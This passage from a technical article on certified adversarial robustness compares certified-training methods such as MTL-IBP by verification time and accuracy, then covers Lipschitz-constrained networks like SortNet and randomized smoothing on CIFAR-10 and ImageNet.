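| SABR | 7 | 44 | 11 | 18 |
| TAPS | 31 | 31 | 9 | 11 |
| STAPS | 13 | 83 | 28 | 12 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 75 | 6 | 16 |

Verifying the MTL-IBP network on the 10,000 test images at 2/255 took 75 hours, an average of 27 seconds per image. This is manageable for a benchmark but too slow for a system that must certify each input as it arrives. On TinyImageNet, training took longer than verification, with MTL-IBP needing about 42 hours to train and 1.4 hours to verify.

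### Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Two other approaches avoid relaxing the network layer by layer. Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how fast any score can change with the input. If no score can change by more than ε within the radius, a margin above 2ε guarantees the prediction, and checking the margin takes a single prediction. Most such networks use Euclidean distance, but SortNet uses the maximum norm and has also reached ImageNet64, with a certified accuracy of 9.54% at 1/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it reaches 40.39%, more than any ReLU network above, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Its guarantee holds only with high probability and usually covers Euclidean distance. Because it needs only the network's predictions, it can handle much larger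 problems, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied it to full-size ImageNet photographs in 2019. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover changes of up to 8/255 in all of them. In the maximum norm, the best smoothing results that Mao and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 are 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, well below those of certified training.
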